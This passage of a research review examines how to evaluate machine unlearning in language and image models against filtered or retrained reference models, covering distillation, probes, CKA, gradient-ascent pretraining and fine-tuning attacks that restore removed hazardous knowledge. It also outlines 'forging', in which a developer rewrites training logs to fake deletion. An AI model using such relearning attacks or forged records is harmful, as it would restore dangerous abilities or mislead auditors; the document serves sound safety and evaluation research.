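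The researchers answered that a teacher's predictions can reveal unwanted knowledge even on harmless text. Suppose a model should forget that a company has a data centre in one town, and the training text includes a harmless sentence about its data centre in another. Where the sentence names the second town, the teacher also gives the first a high probability, so a student that copies these probabilities learns about both. Removing the sentences about the first town before distillation doesn't prevent this, but changing the teacher's predictions can.

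Whether distillation removes an unwanted subject seems to depend on how closely that subject is mixed with permitted text. Removing the forget text before distillation worked for Korean but failed in a preliminary test on children's stories. In another test, the researchers made a small model unlearn how to tell stories involving trees before distilling it, but this failed too, because the student easily relearned the ability. They say filtering the data would have prevented this. For a subject like virology, which overlaps with much of medicine and biology, a distilled model may therefore be a worse substitute for retraining than a model trained on filtered data.

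The results on WMDP were also weaker than those for Korean and arithmetic. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, with α at 0.25. They distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount used in the model's original training. Resistance to relearning improved, but MMLU accuracy fell from 55% to 49%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. With α at 0.6, the value used for the main comparisons in the small experiments, MMLU accuracy was 25%, the same as random guessing. Lee and colleagues expect companies to do better because they have the original corpus and more compute. They had no version of Gemma 2 pretrained without the hazardous text, so the experiment doesn't show how close UNDO comes to a reference.

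In a later personal account, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, the paper's lead author goes further and suspects that no post-hoc method can both use little compute and be robust. The author argues that a network doesn't store an ability in a separate place, so removing it means rebuilding weights that support many other abilities. Robust removal would then require heavy damage to the weights, though that damage alone wouldn't be enough. The author also notes that subliminal learning transfers traits only if teacher and student started from the same weights. This could explain why a student with new random weights doesn't acquire the teacher's suppressed abilities.

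This may be right, but the oracle-matching experiment doesn't establish it. The experiment used tiny models and tested only training on outputs. A method that finds and changes the weights responsible for an ability might do better.

### What a probe finds in a retrained model

If outputs don't show what a model has kept, researchers can examine its activations. A common tool is the *linear probe*, a single new layer trained to recognize something, such as a type of image, from the frozen model's activations alone. *An Illusion of Unlearning?* (Gao, Unal and colleagues, 2026) used probes on image classifiers that had unlearned whole classes. Many of these models never gave the right answer for a forgotten class, yet a probe could still identify it with nearly the original accuracy. Unlearning had mostly changed how the last layer used the activations, which still distinguished the forgotten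 class from the others.

It is tempting to conclude that the forgotten class is still in the model, but Gao and colleagues' own results show why this doesn't follow without a reference. They also trained models from scratch without the forgotten classes. These are the probe accuracies on those classes, in percent:

| Model | CIFAR-10, 1 class removed | CIFAR-100, 1 class removed | CIFAR-100, 10 classes removed | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes removed |
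|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 66.1 |
| Retrained | 77.4 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 30.4 |
| Random labels | 92.5 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 57.8 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 54.7 |

The random-label method fine-tunes the model on forget-set images with random labels. SCRUB trains the model to differ from the original on the forget set and match it elsewhere. NegGrad+ works much like GradDiff.

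The retrained CIFAR-10 model never trained on the forgotten class, yet a probe identifies it 77% of the time. The features that the model learned from other animals and vehicles are enough to separate the new class from the rest. SCRUB's probe accuracy of 75% is therefore no evidence of leftover knowledge, while the 92.5% for random labels is 15 points above the retrained model. With one class removed from CIFAR-100, the retrained model has the highest probe accuracy of all the models, including the original. That figure is noisy because the test set has only 100 images of each class, but it shows that a model can score high on a probe without having trained on the class.

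On Tiny-ImageNet, by contrast, the unlearned models' probe accuracy is at least 24 points above the retrained model's, which is good evidence that they kept some information about the forgotten data. Gao and colleagues treat lower probe accuracy as better and propose a method that reduces it. The retrained model's accuracy is a better target, and NegGrad+ is already ten points below it on CIFAR-10.

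The same caution applies to language models. A model pretrained without virology texts would still learn about cells, proteins and infections from other texts, so a probe on its activations could probably pick out passages about viruses.

### Comparing activations with several retrained models

In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) compared activations more directly. They retrained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 without one class, using ten different seeds, to see how much retrained models differ from each other. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA) because subtracting the activations of separately trained models can be meaningless.

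To compute CKA, they run the same n images through two models and put the activations in the rows of two tables, X and Y. The product XXᵀ then contains a number for every pair of images that describes how alike their activations are in the first model, and YYᵀ does the same for the second. CKA is the cosine similarity between these two sets of numbers:

CKA = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ ÷ (‖XXᵀ‖ · ‖YYᵀ‖).

The measure is 1 if the relative similarities between images are the same in both models' activations. Rotating or doubling all of a model's activations doesn't change it.

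The last column of this table gives each model's average CKA with the retrained models on images of the forgotten class:

| Model | Accuracy on forgotten class (%) | Membership inference (%) | CKA with retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7 | 81.1 | 0.580 |
| Another retrained model | 0.0 | 26.3 | 0.800 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 40.2 | 0.517 |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 0.0 | 4.9 | 0.603 |
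| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 4.2 | 0.087 |

All three unlearning methods reach zero accuracy, as retraining does, but none is close to 0.8 in its activations. SCRUB even left the model further from the retrained ones than the original was. Yong and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a small part of the forget set and found that the mismatch can make the forgotten class quicker to recover. They treat a mismatch as evidence of failure only if it exceeds the usual differences between retrained models, and they don't treat a match as proof of complete forgetting.

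However, these models' outputs also differ from those of the retrained models. A retrained model scores 26.3% on the membership test, while Amnesiac scores 4.2% and SCRUB 40.2%. The results show that zero accuracy is a weak criterion, but not whether full agreement in outputs would be enough, which Lee and colleagues' experiment does test.

Yong and colleagues also prove that two models can have identical outputs but different activations. For example, doubling the activations in the last hidden layer and halving the weights applied to them leaves the outputs unchanged. This change in activations has nothing to do with forgotten data, so we can conclude little about unlearning from the theorem alone. Useful evidence would be a difference that CKA can detect and that is larger than the variation among retrained models. Hubble and *Deep Ignorance* have only one model for each main setting,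 so neither can show how large that variation is for language models.

### The same weights from different data

Even weights identical to those of a retrained model would not prove that a developer had removed the data. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) argues that training with and without an example can lead to the same weights. It compares a model to a castle built from borrowed Lego blocks. If two friends lent identical blocks and one wants his back, the builder can give him the other friend's spare block and leave the castle unchanged.

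The argument relies on how training uses data. Each step computes an update for every example in a small batch and applies the average. Different batches can have nearly the same average, especially if they are large. Let σ² be the variance of the updates from single examples, summed over all the weights. The probability that the average over b examples is at least ε away from its expected value is at most

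σ² ÷ (b · ε²).

With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, this is 1%. Two independent batches of that size would then have averages within 0.2 of each other at least 98% of the time.

A dishonest developer could exploit this without retraining. Suppose the developer logged every training batch and the weights after each step. For each step that used the unwanted example, the developer tries many batches without it, picks the one whose update is closest to the original, and replaces the original batch with it in the log. The model does not change, but the log now describes a training run that never used the example. Thudi and colleagues call this *forging*. On a small classifier of handwritten digits, the forged steps led to weights within about 10⁻⁶ of the real ones when the batches were large.

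They conclude that unlearning is well defined only for the algorithm that produced a model. The definition by Ginart and colleagues already applies to algorithms, since it compares the distributions of models that two procedures produce. The argument therefore weakens claims based on the weights of one finished model more than it weakens retraining as a standard.

Forging is also harder in practice than this suggests. An auditor who repeats a training step won't get exactly the logged weights, because hardware can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measures these harmless errors in several kinds of network. The errors from existing forging attacks were often several orders of magnitude larger, so a careful auditor would notice them. *The Measure of Deception* (Dixit,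 Hui and Saab, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a randomly drawn example has a vanishingly small chance of working as a forgery, though a dishonest developer would search for one rather than draw at random.

These replies help only if the auditor can examine the training process, as Thudi and colleagues recommend. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove that a computation was done correctly without revealing the data.

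Whether identical weights are enough depends on the reason for unlearning. If a developer wants a model to lack an ability, weights identical to those of a retrained model are enough, because the two models would respond identically to any prompt or further training. If someone has asked for their data to be deleted, identical weights don't show that the developer deleted it. Similarly, researchers who use another developer's filtered model as a reference can't confirm from its weights that the developer left out the flagged documents, so they need the corpus, the filter's decisions and a record of the training run.

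## Is never having seen the data the best achievable result?

A model that never trained on the unwanted data can be a standard to match, which a method can miss in either direction, or an upper limit on what any method can achieve. For a deletion request, such a model is a standard, and matching it is the best possible result. But a developer who wants hazardous knowledge to be hard to acquire can do better than such a model. Glarou and Jaggi did so with DETER, which pretrains a model on filtered data and also trains it to predict some of the removed documents badly.

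### When more forgetting is an error

Cong and colleagues describe when the usual substitutes for a retrained model are correct. Training a model to refuse is correct only if the retrained model would refuse. Training it to give every answer equal probability is correct only if the retrained model would do the same, and suppressing an answer is correct only if the retrained model would almost never give it.

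They write the change that unlearning should make to an answer y as

Δ(y) = log p_original(y) − log p_retrained(y).

Suppose the original model gives a probability of 0.90 to a novelist's true birthplace and 0.01 to Vienna, while a retrained model gives them 0.10 and 0.15. Then Δ is about 2.2 for the true birthplace and −2.7 for Vienna. To match the retrained model, unlearning has to make the true birthplace less likely and Vienna more likely. A method that only suppresses the right answer won't necessarily give wrong answers the same probabilities as the retrained model does.

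Suppressing an answer too much can also leave the unlearned model far from the retrained one. If the retrained model gives a correct answer a probability of 0.80 and the unlearned model gives it 0.05, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is at least 1.9. At 0.001, the divergence is at least 5.0, and it grows without limit as the unlearned model's probability approaches zero.

Safety researchers often have a different aim. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford wanted models that were as bad as possible at medicine and nearly normal at everything else. With that aim, no loss of medical ability is too great, and a model trained on filtered data is just one candidate for achieving it.

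### Training against the removed documents

Glarou and Jaggi also removed medical documents from FineWeb-Edu, and trained models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters. They used a classifier to rank the documents by medical content, then removed the highest-ranked ones until they had cut 20% of all tokens. On a test sample, this caught 99% of medical documents, but more than half of the removed documents weren't medical.

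The filtered baseline trained only on the text that remained after filtering. The DETER models trained on the same text, but after every 50 ordinary steps they took one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5% of the corpus. This added about 2% to the training compute.

To test the models, they fine-tuned each one on PubMed articles and counted how many tokens it needed to predict unseen PubMed articles as well as an unfiltered model did. They used whichever learning rate got each model there fastest. These are the results at the largest size, with losses given relative to the unfiltered model:

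| Model | PubMed loss before fine-tuning | Loss on medical answers | Loss on biology answers | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | +0.21 | +1.27 | +0.44 | 0.10 million |
| Filtered, then RMU | +4.05 | +4.69 | +1.13 | 0.15 million |
| DETER | +8.04 | +4.09 | +0.59 | 2.09 million |

DETER needed about 20 times as many tokens as filtering alone, up from 3 times at the smallest size. A model trained with individual medical tokens filtered out needed 0.23 million. The 20-fold ratio is imprecise because each fine-tuning step used 40,960 tokens, and the model trained with filtering alone caught up in two or three steps. The ratio would be 26 for two steps and 17 for three. DETER's advantage is still real, since it took about 50 steps.

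The table shows that RMU adds a little to filtering, but not how RMU alone compares with filtering, because Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the filtered model. Rathi and Radford had applied it to an unfiltered one.

Timing seems to matter more than the choice of loss. At 521 million parameters, Glarou and Jaggi also applied gradient ascent to the finished filtered model, using the same medical documents and a term to protect other abilities. The resulting model needed 1.06 times as many tokens as the filtered model, compared with 13.5 times for DETER.

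A high loss before fine-tuning again did not reliably predict resistance. RMU made the largest model worse at medical answers than DETER did, but the damage was far easier to undo. In another test, on the smallest model, ordinary training and gradient ascent shared the optimizer's running averages of past updates. With this sharing, PubMed loss rose by 11 instead of 0.5 and loss on biology text rose by almost 26, but resistance did not increase.

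### Better than the reference, but further from it

DETER badly overshoots the standard set by retraining, because retraining on the filtered corpus would hardly ever produce a model as bad at predicting PubMed text as the largest DETER model. That model's PubMed loss is 7.8 higher than the filtered model's, so it typically gives the actual next token about 1/2,500 of the probability that the filtered model gives it.

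Glarou and Jaggi also trained some models to imitate a small filtered model on the medical documents, instead of using gradient ascent. Gradient ascent gave more resistance for the same damage to general text. In this setting, then, the method that moved further from a filtered model's predictions was the better safeguard.

DETER would be unsuitable for deletion requests even if its outputs were normal, because it still trains on the removed documents, with the sign of the update reversed. A patient's record among them would influence the model throughout pretraining, and an unusually high loss on that record might reveal that it was in the training data.

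It is also unclear why the DETER models learn medicine more slowly, a question Glarou and Jaggi leave open. The models may contain less medical knowledge, or their weights may simply be arranged in a way that slows fine-tuning. Rosati and colleagues' rescaling experiment shows that the second explanation is possible, because it changed a model's learning speed without changing its outputs.

The protection is also limited. Every model reached the unfiltered model's PubMed loss, and DETER needed only 2.09 million tokens to do so, or 0.01% of its pretraining. When Glarou and Jaggi continued the attack to 16 million tokens, DETER still gave worse medical answers than the filtered model, but no longer worse than the token-filtered one. They pretrained each model with only one seed.

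O'Brien and colleagues provide more evidence that it's possible to do better than filtering alone. Adding circuit breaking to their filtered models made them more resistant to attacks that perturb activations, while results on most other tests were similar.

### Why 0.1 million tokens in one study and 300 million in another?

Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model caught up after 0.1 million tokens, yet O'Brien and colleagues reported that their filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million. The experiments differ in almost every respect:

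| | Glarou and Jaggi | O'Brien and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Medicine | Biological threats |
| Parameters | Up to 1.03 billion | 6.9 billion |
| Training tokens per parameter | About 20 | About 80 |
| Text removed | 20% of tokens | 8–9% of documents (strong filter) |
| Fine-tuning learning rate | Fastest of several, 10⁻³ for the largest filtered model | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Measure of recovery | Loss on unseen PubMed articles | Correct answers on WMDP-Bio |

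How recovery was measured probably explains much of the contrast. Before any fine-tuning, the filtered medical model's PubMed loss was only 0.21 above the unfiltered model's. The filtered model could close such a small gap by learning how PubMed articles are written, without learning much medicine.

Glarou and Jaggi's results support this explanation. At 521 million parameters, the filtered model's loss on medical answers was 1.37 above the unfiltered model's before fine-tuning and 1.54 above it when the two models' PubMed losses matched. By then, the filtered model had caught up at predicting articles but had become slightly worse at answering questions. O'Brien and colleagues measured answers, so the two results don't contradict each other.

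Anyone with access to the WMDP papers could test this further on the released *Deep Ignorance* models. They could hold back some of the papers, fine-tune the models on the rest, and record the loss on the held-back papers and the WMDP-Bio score. If the explanation is right, the filtered model should soon match the original unfiltered model's loss but still score well below it on WMDP-Bio.

The learning rate is just as easy to test. Rates for different optimizers aren't directly comparable, and large models usually need lower rates. But even with the AdamW optimizer, the best rate for Glarou and Jaggi's filtered models was 25 times the one in *Deep Ignorance*, so a higher rate might have restored knowledge sooner in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues say they made their attacks as strong as they could, but warn that other attacks would probably work better.

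Size alone is a less promising explanation. The filtered model needed slightly fewer tokens to catch up at the largest medical model size (0.10 million) than at the smallest (0.13 million). If that trend continued, a model with 6.9 billion parameters would catch up even sooner. Rathi and Radford did find that filtering became more effective with size, but they measured this in pretraining compute, not fine-tuning tokens. A proper test would require pretraining pairs of models at several sizes and fine-tuning them all the same way.

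How the choice of subject affects filtering is still conjecture. Medicine is much broader than the precise facts for which O'Brien and colleagues expect filtering to work best, and a model can learn a good deal about it from biology and everyday writing. Isolating the effect of the subject would require training otherwise identical models on the same corpus, one with a broad subject removed and the other with a narrow one removed.

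The medical filter had 99% recall and 45% precision, and the *Deep Ignorance* word list had 98% and 44%. These similar figures don't show that the filters left equal amounts of relevant text, because the researchers used different test documents and defined their subjects differently. If the missed medical documents were of ordinary length, the largest medical model still trained on roughly 20 million tokens from them, about 200 times what it later needed to catch up. An experiment that varied only the share of missed documents would show how much they matter.

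### What a retrained model may still do

Even a perfect retrained model would disappoint many people who ask for unlearning, because it may still answer from other sources, invent an answer, or use information that a user supplies in the prompt.

Cooper and colleagues trace these disappointments to a confusion between *removal*, which takes the effect of particular training data out of a model, and *suppression*, which keeps particular content out of its outputs. Retraining achieves removal but doesn't guarantee suppression. For example, if a developer deletes every page containing someone's phone number and retrains, the new model still learns what phone numbers look like and could produce that number.

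Inferences are a more serious problem. Suppose a developer retrains a model without a woman's medical records, but the retained data include people of similar age and background. If a user enters her details, the model may correctly infer that she has diabetes. Cooper and colleagues add that a false inference could also violate her privacy, so a retrained model's invented answers can harm her too.

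Removing more data doesn't necessarily make a model safe, since even high school chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules. Prompts can also supply information that was filtered out of the training data. For example, the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models answered questions about an abstract included in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues point out that this can be useful if a company keeps its model's weights private, because the company could give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive research.

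Retraining can expose the removed data. Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that someone with access to both the old model and the retrained one can extract more of that data than someone with only the old model.

Cooper and colleagues don't think suppression is a complete answer either. A filter that blocks pictures of Spiderman has to recognize Spiderman, so the information remains somewhere in the system. People can also put a harmless output to harmful use, which neither removal nor suppression can prevent. They advise courts and regulators to decide what counts as a reasonable effort for each purpose. The law doesn't always require removal. In 2019 the European Union's highest court required Google to hide certain search results from users in the EU, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data.

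They also warn against using a retrained model as evidence in a copyright case. An AI company might retrain without an artist's work, get a similar picture, and argue that the work hadn't caused the original output. But copies or imitations of the work may still be in the training data. A different picture wouldn't prove that the work had caused the original output either, since two models trained on identical data can produce different pictures.

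Yoon and colleagues reply that factual accuracy and non-disclosure are separate policy goals, and that unlearning shouldn't suppress any ability that the retrained model has. This is a convincing defence of the definition, and Cooper and colleagues mostly agree with it, since they also distinguish removal from suppression. But it leaves a practical problem for a developer who has to do both. After a deletion request, the developer might remove a person's records and then train the model to refuse questions about that person. The refusals would move the model further from the retrained reference, so the developer would need to check the removal before adding them.

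## How should a study use a filtered model as its reference?

A study needs two models pretrained in the same way, one on a full corpus and one on a filtered version of it. The researchers apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and measure how much the result differs from the filtered model. They also need to know how much two filtered models would differ by chance. Few groups can pretrain a large model more than once, but they can estimate this difference roughly with smaller models.

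### Building a matched pair

The filtered and unfiltered models should have the same architecture, starting weights, learning-rate schedule and number of training tokens. Before training, the researchers decide what the subject covers and build the filter. They also keep some of the flagged documents out of both models' training data, so that they can measure loss on these documents without giving the unfiltered model an advantage from memorizing them.

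The order of the data is harder to match. If a filter removes 8% of the documents and the rest move up to close the gaps, nearly every batch in the filtered run differs from the one at the same step in the unfiltered run. It's better to leave each permitted document in its original place and fill the gaps with other permitted text, although the models then differ by the filler as well as the removed documents. Wei and colleagues could keep the order almost unchanged in Hubble because the inserted texts were such a small part of the corpus.

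Loss masking needs no filler, because it leaves the flagged text in place. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) compared masking with removing whole documents, using models trained on chess games. The skill to withhold was responding to check. Removing games that contained a check delayed the skill 78–87% as much as masking the same share of replies to check. The two approaches would therefore give similar but not identical references.

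Any later training, such as chat fine-tuning, should be the same for both models, with the stages in the same order. It should also use the same filter as pretraining, or it may teach the filtered model what pretraining left out. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025), four copies of a language model went through the same fine-tuning stages in different orders, and gradient ascent then affected them differently.

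### Applying the unlearning method

A study of how unlearning methods would perform in practice should not tune them against the filtered model, because developers won't have such a reference. Dorna and colleagues avoided this tuning. A study of how close a method can get to the filtered model may tune against it, but should then measure the final distances on questions that weren't used for tuning.

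Researchers with a filtered reference could run each unlearning method until the model's accuracy on the removed subject equals the reference's, then compare the other measures. Otherwise, a method may seem to damage neighbouring subjects less just because it ran for fewer steps. *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026), which tests whether a fact unlearned in some languages survives in others, similarly compares methods only after they have produced equal forgetting in the languages used for unlearning.

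Applying the unlearning method to the filtered model would also help. That model has much less of the unwanted knowledge to remove, so most of the damage the method does to it is a side effect. O'Brien and colleagues released filtered models with circuit breaking already applied, so anyone can run this check on circuit breaking without training anything.

### What to measure

- *The removed subject.* Accuracy alone is too coarse. The study should also compare the probabilities that the two models give to each answer, and the answers they write freely.
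- *Neighbouring subjects.* For virology, these include cell biology, immunology and general medicine. The reference shows how much loss to expect here.
- *General ability.* This covers subjects that the filter should hardly affect, such as history or everyday reasoning.
- *Relearning speed.* The researchers fine-tune both models on the subject at several learning rates and use the fastest for each. They repeat the test with harmless text, which can't teach the subject.

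Rosati and colleagues exposed a weakness in relearning speed as a measure when they changed it by rescaling a model's weights. A control from Marosi and Antal might help. They taught chess models either the true replies to check or a false version of the rule, made by shuffling the move labels. Models with random starting weights needed almost the same number of tokens to learn either. Models that had trained on everything except replies to check needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the false rule as for the true one, so their head start was specific to real chess.

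For virology, the control could be a set of questions with shuffled answers. If an unlearned model learns both the true and the shuffled answers faster than the reference does, its weights may be easier to train. If it is faster only on the true answers, it has probably kept some virology knowledge.

### How much would another training run change the scores?

Error bars on test scores usually cover only the variation from the choice of questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a fine-tuning recipe with new seeds and found that the variation between runs was about twice as large. A study that trains its filtered model only once can't measure this variation between runs.

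The usual solution is to repeat the training with small models. *ReScraper* (2026), a study of cleaning web text, pretrained a 400-million-parameter model with five seeds on each of two corpora. The average benchmark scores were 0.154 and 0.142, each with a standard deviation of about 0.004. Training ten models of that size on 8 billion tokens each would take less than 1% of the compute needed to train one 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens.

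Let s be the standard deviation among the small filtered models. The difference between two independent runs has a standard deviation of √2 · s, so about 95% of chance differences are smaller than 2√2 · s, or roughly 2.8s. The unlearned model and the reference come from different runs, so a gap smaller than 2.8s isn't evidence that unlearning failed. If the two models share a seed, the threshold may be a little lower.

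With only five runs, s is uncertain, and the true value could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. With ten runs, this range narrows to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, released nine new runs at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, which makes ten per size with the original Pythia models. They found that training was generally very consistent, but some runs were outliers, so a study's only large reference could be one as well.

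Using s for a larger model assumes that the variation stays about the same, so researchers should check that assumption at two or three sizes. The measure also has to work at those sizes. Small models score near chance on WMDP, so the spread of their accuracy mostly reflects luck. Loss on the documents set aside earlier is a better measure.

Another option is to repeat only the end of a large run. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) took a 1.6-billion-parameter model that was 90% trained and finished it three times on different data. The average score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points, but scores on one common-sense test ranged from 63.1% to 64.8%. These figures underestimate the full variation because the three versions share most of their training. O'Brien and colleagues released models saved just before annealing, and repeating the annealing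 would take about 1,400 GPU-hours per model.

Training both models of a pair from the same seed can remove some but not all of the noise. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained such pairs with three seeds at 3 billion parameters. On a grammar test, the effect of the extra training stage ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a study with one pair might have got the direction wrong.

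### An invented example

All the numbers in this example are invented. An unfiltered model scores 44% on questions about the removed subject. Researchers apply unlearning methods A and B to it and compare the results with a filtered reference. From small retrainings, they estimate that the standard deviation between runs is 1 point on each test and 4 million tokens on relearning.

| Measure | Filtered reference | Method A | Method B |
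|---|---|---|---|
| Removed subject (% correct) | 36 | 26 | 38 |
| Neighbouring subjects (% correct) | 52 | 44 | 51 |
| General ability (% correct) | 56 | 55 | 54 |
| Tokens needed to relearn the subject (millions) | 40 | 2 | 10 |

On the removed subject, B is 2 points from the reference and A is 10 points away, further than the unfiltered model, which was 8 points away. A would win easily if lower were better, because its score is close to random guessing. A has also lost 8 points too many on neighbouring subjects. On general ability, A is slightly closer to the reference, but both methods are within the 2.8 points that chance could explain.

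On relearning, both methods differ from the reference by more than the roughly 11 million tokens that chance could explain. Method B's test scores are close to the reference's, but it relearns four times as fast. Averaging the four distances into one number would hide this difference, so the study should report them separately.

*Linguistic Loopholes* uses a scale on which 0 matches the reference and 1 matches the original model. On the removed subject, A's distance from the reference is 1.25 on this scale and B's is 0.25. The scale divides by the gap between the original and the reference, so it is useful only where the two clearly differ. On general ability they may be almost equal, which would make the results meaningless.

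### What to report

Yoon and colleagues recommend stating where the reference came from, what it approximates and what it doesn't. They also recommend reporting distances to the reference and judging the loss of other abilities against it instead of against the original model. *FAME* (2025), a benchmark of invented actors, likewise marks the method closest to the reference as best in its results table, rather than the one with the lowest forget score.

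A study using the strong-filter model from *Deep Ignorance* could describe its reference briefly. The model was trained once, on data that excluded every document flagged by a word list. It approximates a model trained without text on biological threats, as that list defines them, rather than one that lacks only the WMDP papers. Its training data also lacked many documents on other subjects and repeated some permitted text.

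Yoon and colleagues accept weaker substitutes when retraining isn't possible, including a smaller-scale study or the last checkpoint before the model trained on the forget set. Researchers who use one must state what it leaves out. A small model, for instance, may be unable to work out a removed fact from general science.

### Training a new pair or reusing an old one

A common rule puts training compute at six operations per parameter per token, two for making the prediction and four for working out the update. For a model the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*, that gives

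6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² operations.

O'Brien and colleagues estimated that their runs used about 8.3 operations per parameter per token, or 3.1 × 10²² in total. The figure is this high mainly because they saved memory by computing some intermediate values twice. At their speed, training a pair takes about 31,000 H100 GPU-hours. Assuming an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour, the pair costs about $78,000, not counting failed runs.

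The Hubble project used about 200,000 GPU-hours on A100s, an older chip. At the training speeds Wei and colleagues report, the eight main models would take roughly 105,000 of those hours. Smaller pairs need much less compute. One of their 1-billion-parameter models took 1,130 GPU-hours to train on 100 billion tokens, so a pair takes 2,260.

Reusing a released pair avoids pretraining. Each fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took 34 GPU-hours. Running four such attacks on seven models (five unlearned models, the unfiltered model and the reference) would take about 950 GPU-hours, or 3% of the compute for a new pair. Unlearning itself usually adds little compute.

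Hubble suits a study of listed texts, and *Deep Ignorance* suits a study of a whole subject. The *Deep Ignorance* release also lets researchers see how much the choice of filter matters, because it includes four models with different combinations of strong and weak filtering in the two training stages. These models score between 34.0% and 36.8% on the robust WMDP questions, compared with 43.0% for the unfiltered model. A study could measure the distance to all four and report the range. Another model in the release was trained on data from a much more permissive filter, which removed only 0.94% of the pretraining documents. It could serve as an example of a reference whose training data still includes much of the subject.

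Training a new pair of models is worthwhile if the study concerns another subject, such as cyberattacks, or needs a wider gap between the two models. For most comparisons of unlearning methods on biology, starting with the released models and using any remaining compute to measure variation across seeds makes more sense.

### Why the reference has to match the model

Suppose researchers apply RMU to Llama 3.1 8B and want to know whether the result resembles a Llama that never trained on dangerous virology. The filtered *Deep Ignorance* models are about the same size, but they're the wrong reference because Llama trained on a different corpus and on about 15 trillion tokens, 27 times as many. A Llama that never trained on dangerous virology would still know much more general biology than the *Deep Ignorance* models do, and might work out many more answers, so the filtered model's 35% on the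 robust questions isn't a suitable target.

Subtracting the filter's effect doesn't work either. Filtering lowered the score in *Deep Ignorance* by about 8 points, but nothing suggests that it would lower Llama's score by the same amount. The mismatch is even greater for a frontier system, which has a secret corpus and extensive post-training.

If tests on a released pair show that a method only hides knowledge in a 6.9-billion-parameter model, developers have good reason to suspect that it does the same in Llama. Success on the pair is weaker evidence that the method removes knowledge from Llama, because Llama has more knowledge to remove and more ways to reconstruct it.

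For models without a matched reference, *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that needs no retraining. The test splits the forget set in half at random and measures how strongly the model's activations on the two halves depend on each other. Training on a set tends to increase this dependence, so the test checks whether the forget set looks more like data the model trained on or data it didn't.

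The test was validated mostly on image classifiers, using five retrained models for each setting. With sets of 1,000 images, it was almost always right for one network but much less reliable for others. It also covers only a listed set of examples, not a whole subject.

### Predicting a larger reference from smaller ones

Researchers could estimate the scores of a large filtered model without training it if the effect of filtering followed a predictable trend. To test for such a trend, they would train pairs at several sizes on the same corpus with the same filter, fit the trend, and check it against a larger pair. Marosi and Antal have done something close to this for narrow skills, such as naming a country's capital.

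They masked a fixed share of the training targets for a skill and measured how much this delayed learning it. To separate the delay from general progress, they compared models at the same *background loss*, the loss on all other text. Using models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters, they predicted the delay for six skills in a 7-billion-parameter model, with an average error of 0.058 in background loss. The predictions also used the ordinary 7-billion-parameter model's progress during training, but no results from the masked one.

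This is encouraging for extrapolation, but all the models came from one training recipe, and a subject like virology is much broader than a list of capitals. Chance also matters at this size. When Marosi and Antal withheld 70% of the targets for capitals, the effect differed between two seeds by 0.31 in log odds, or about 8 percentage points for a skill near 50%.

Relearning speed changes with scale, which a single pair of small models can't reveal. As the chess models improved at everything else, those trained without the withheld targets fell further behind on the skill, but they also needed less data to learn it later. Marosi and Antal measured, in log odds, how far an ordinary model at the same stage exceeded the target level of skill. With each additional unit, the filtered model needed about a tenth as much data in chess and web text, and about a quarter as much for strings that describe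 molecules. A small pair will therefore probably understate how much a large filtered model lacks and overstate how many tokens it needs to catch up.

Distances between activations may not transfer between model sizes either. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) compared TOFU's fine-tuning references at 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Leaving out the same share of the data changed the larger models' activations slightly less. The same distance could therefore be a larger fraction of the gap between the original model and the reference at 8 billion parameters than at 1 billion.

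For a frontier system, only the developer has the corpus needed to train the smaller pairs. If each model in a pair had a tenth of the parameters and trained on a tenth of the tokens, the pair would take about 2% of the compute of the full pretraining run.
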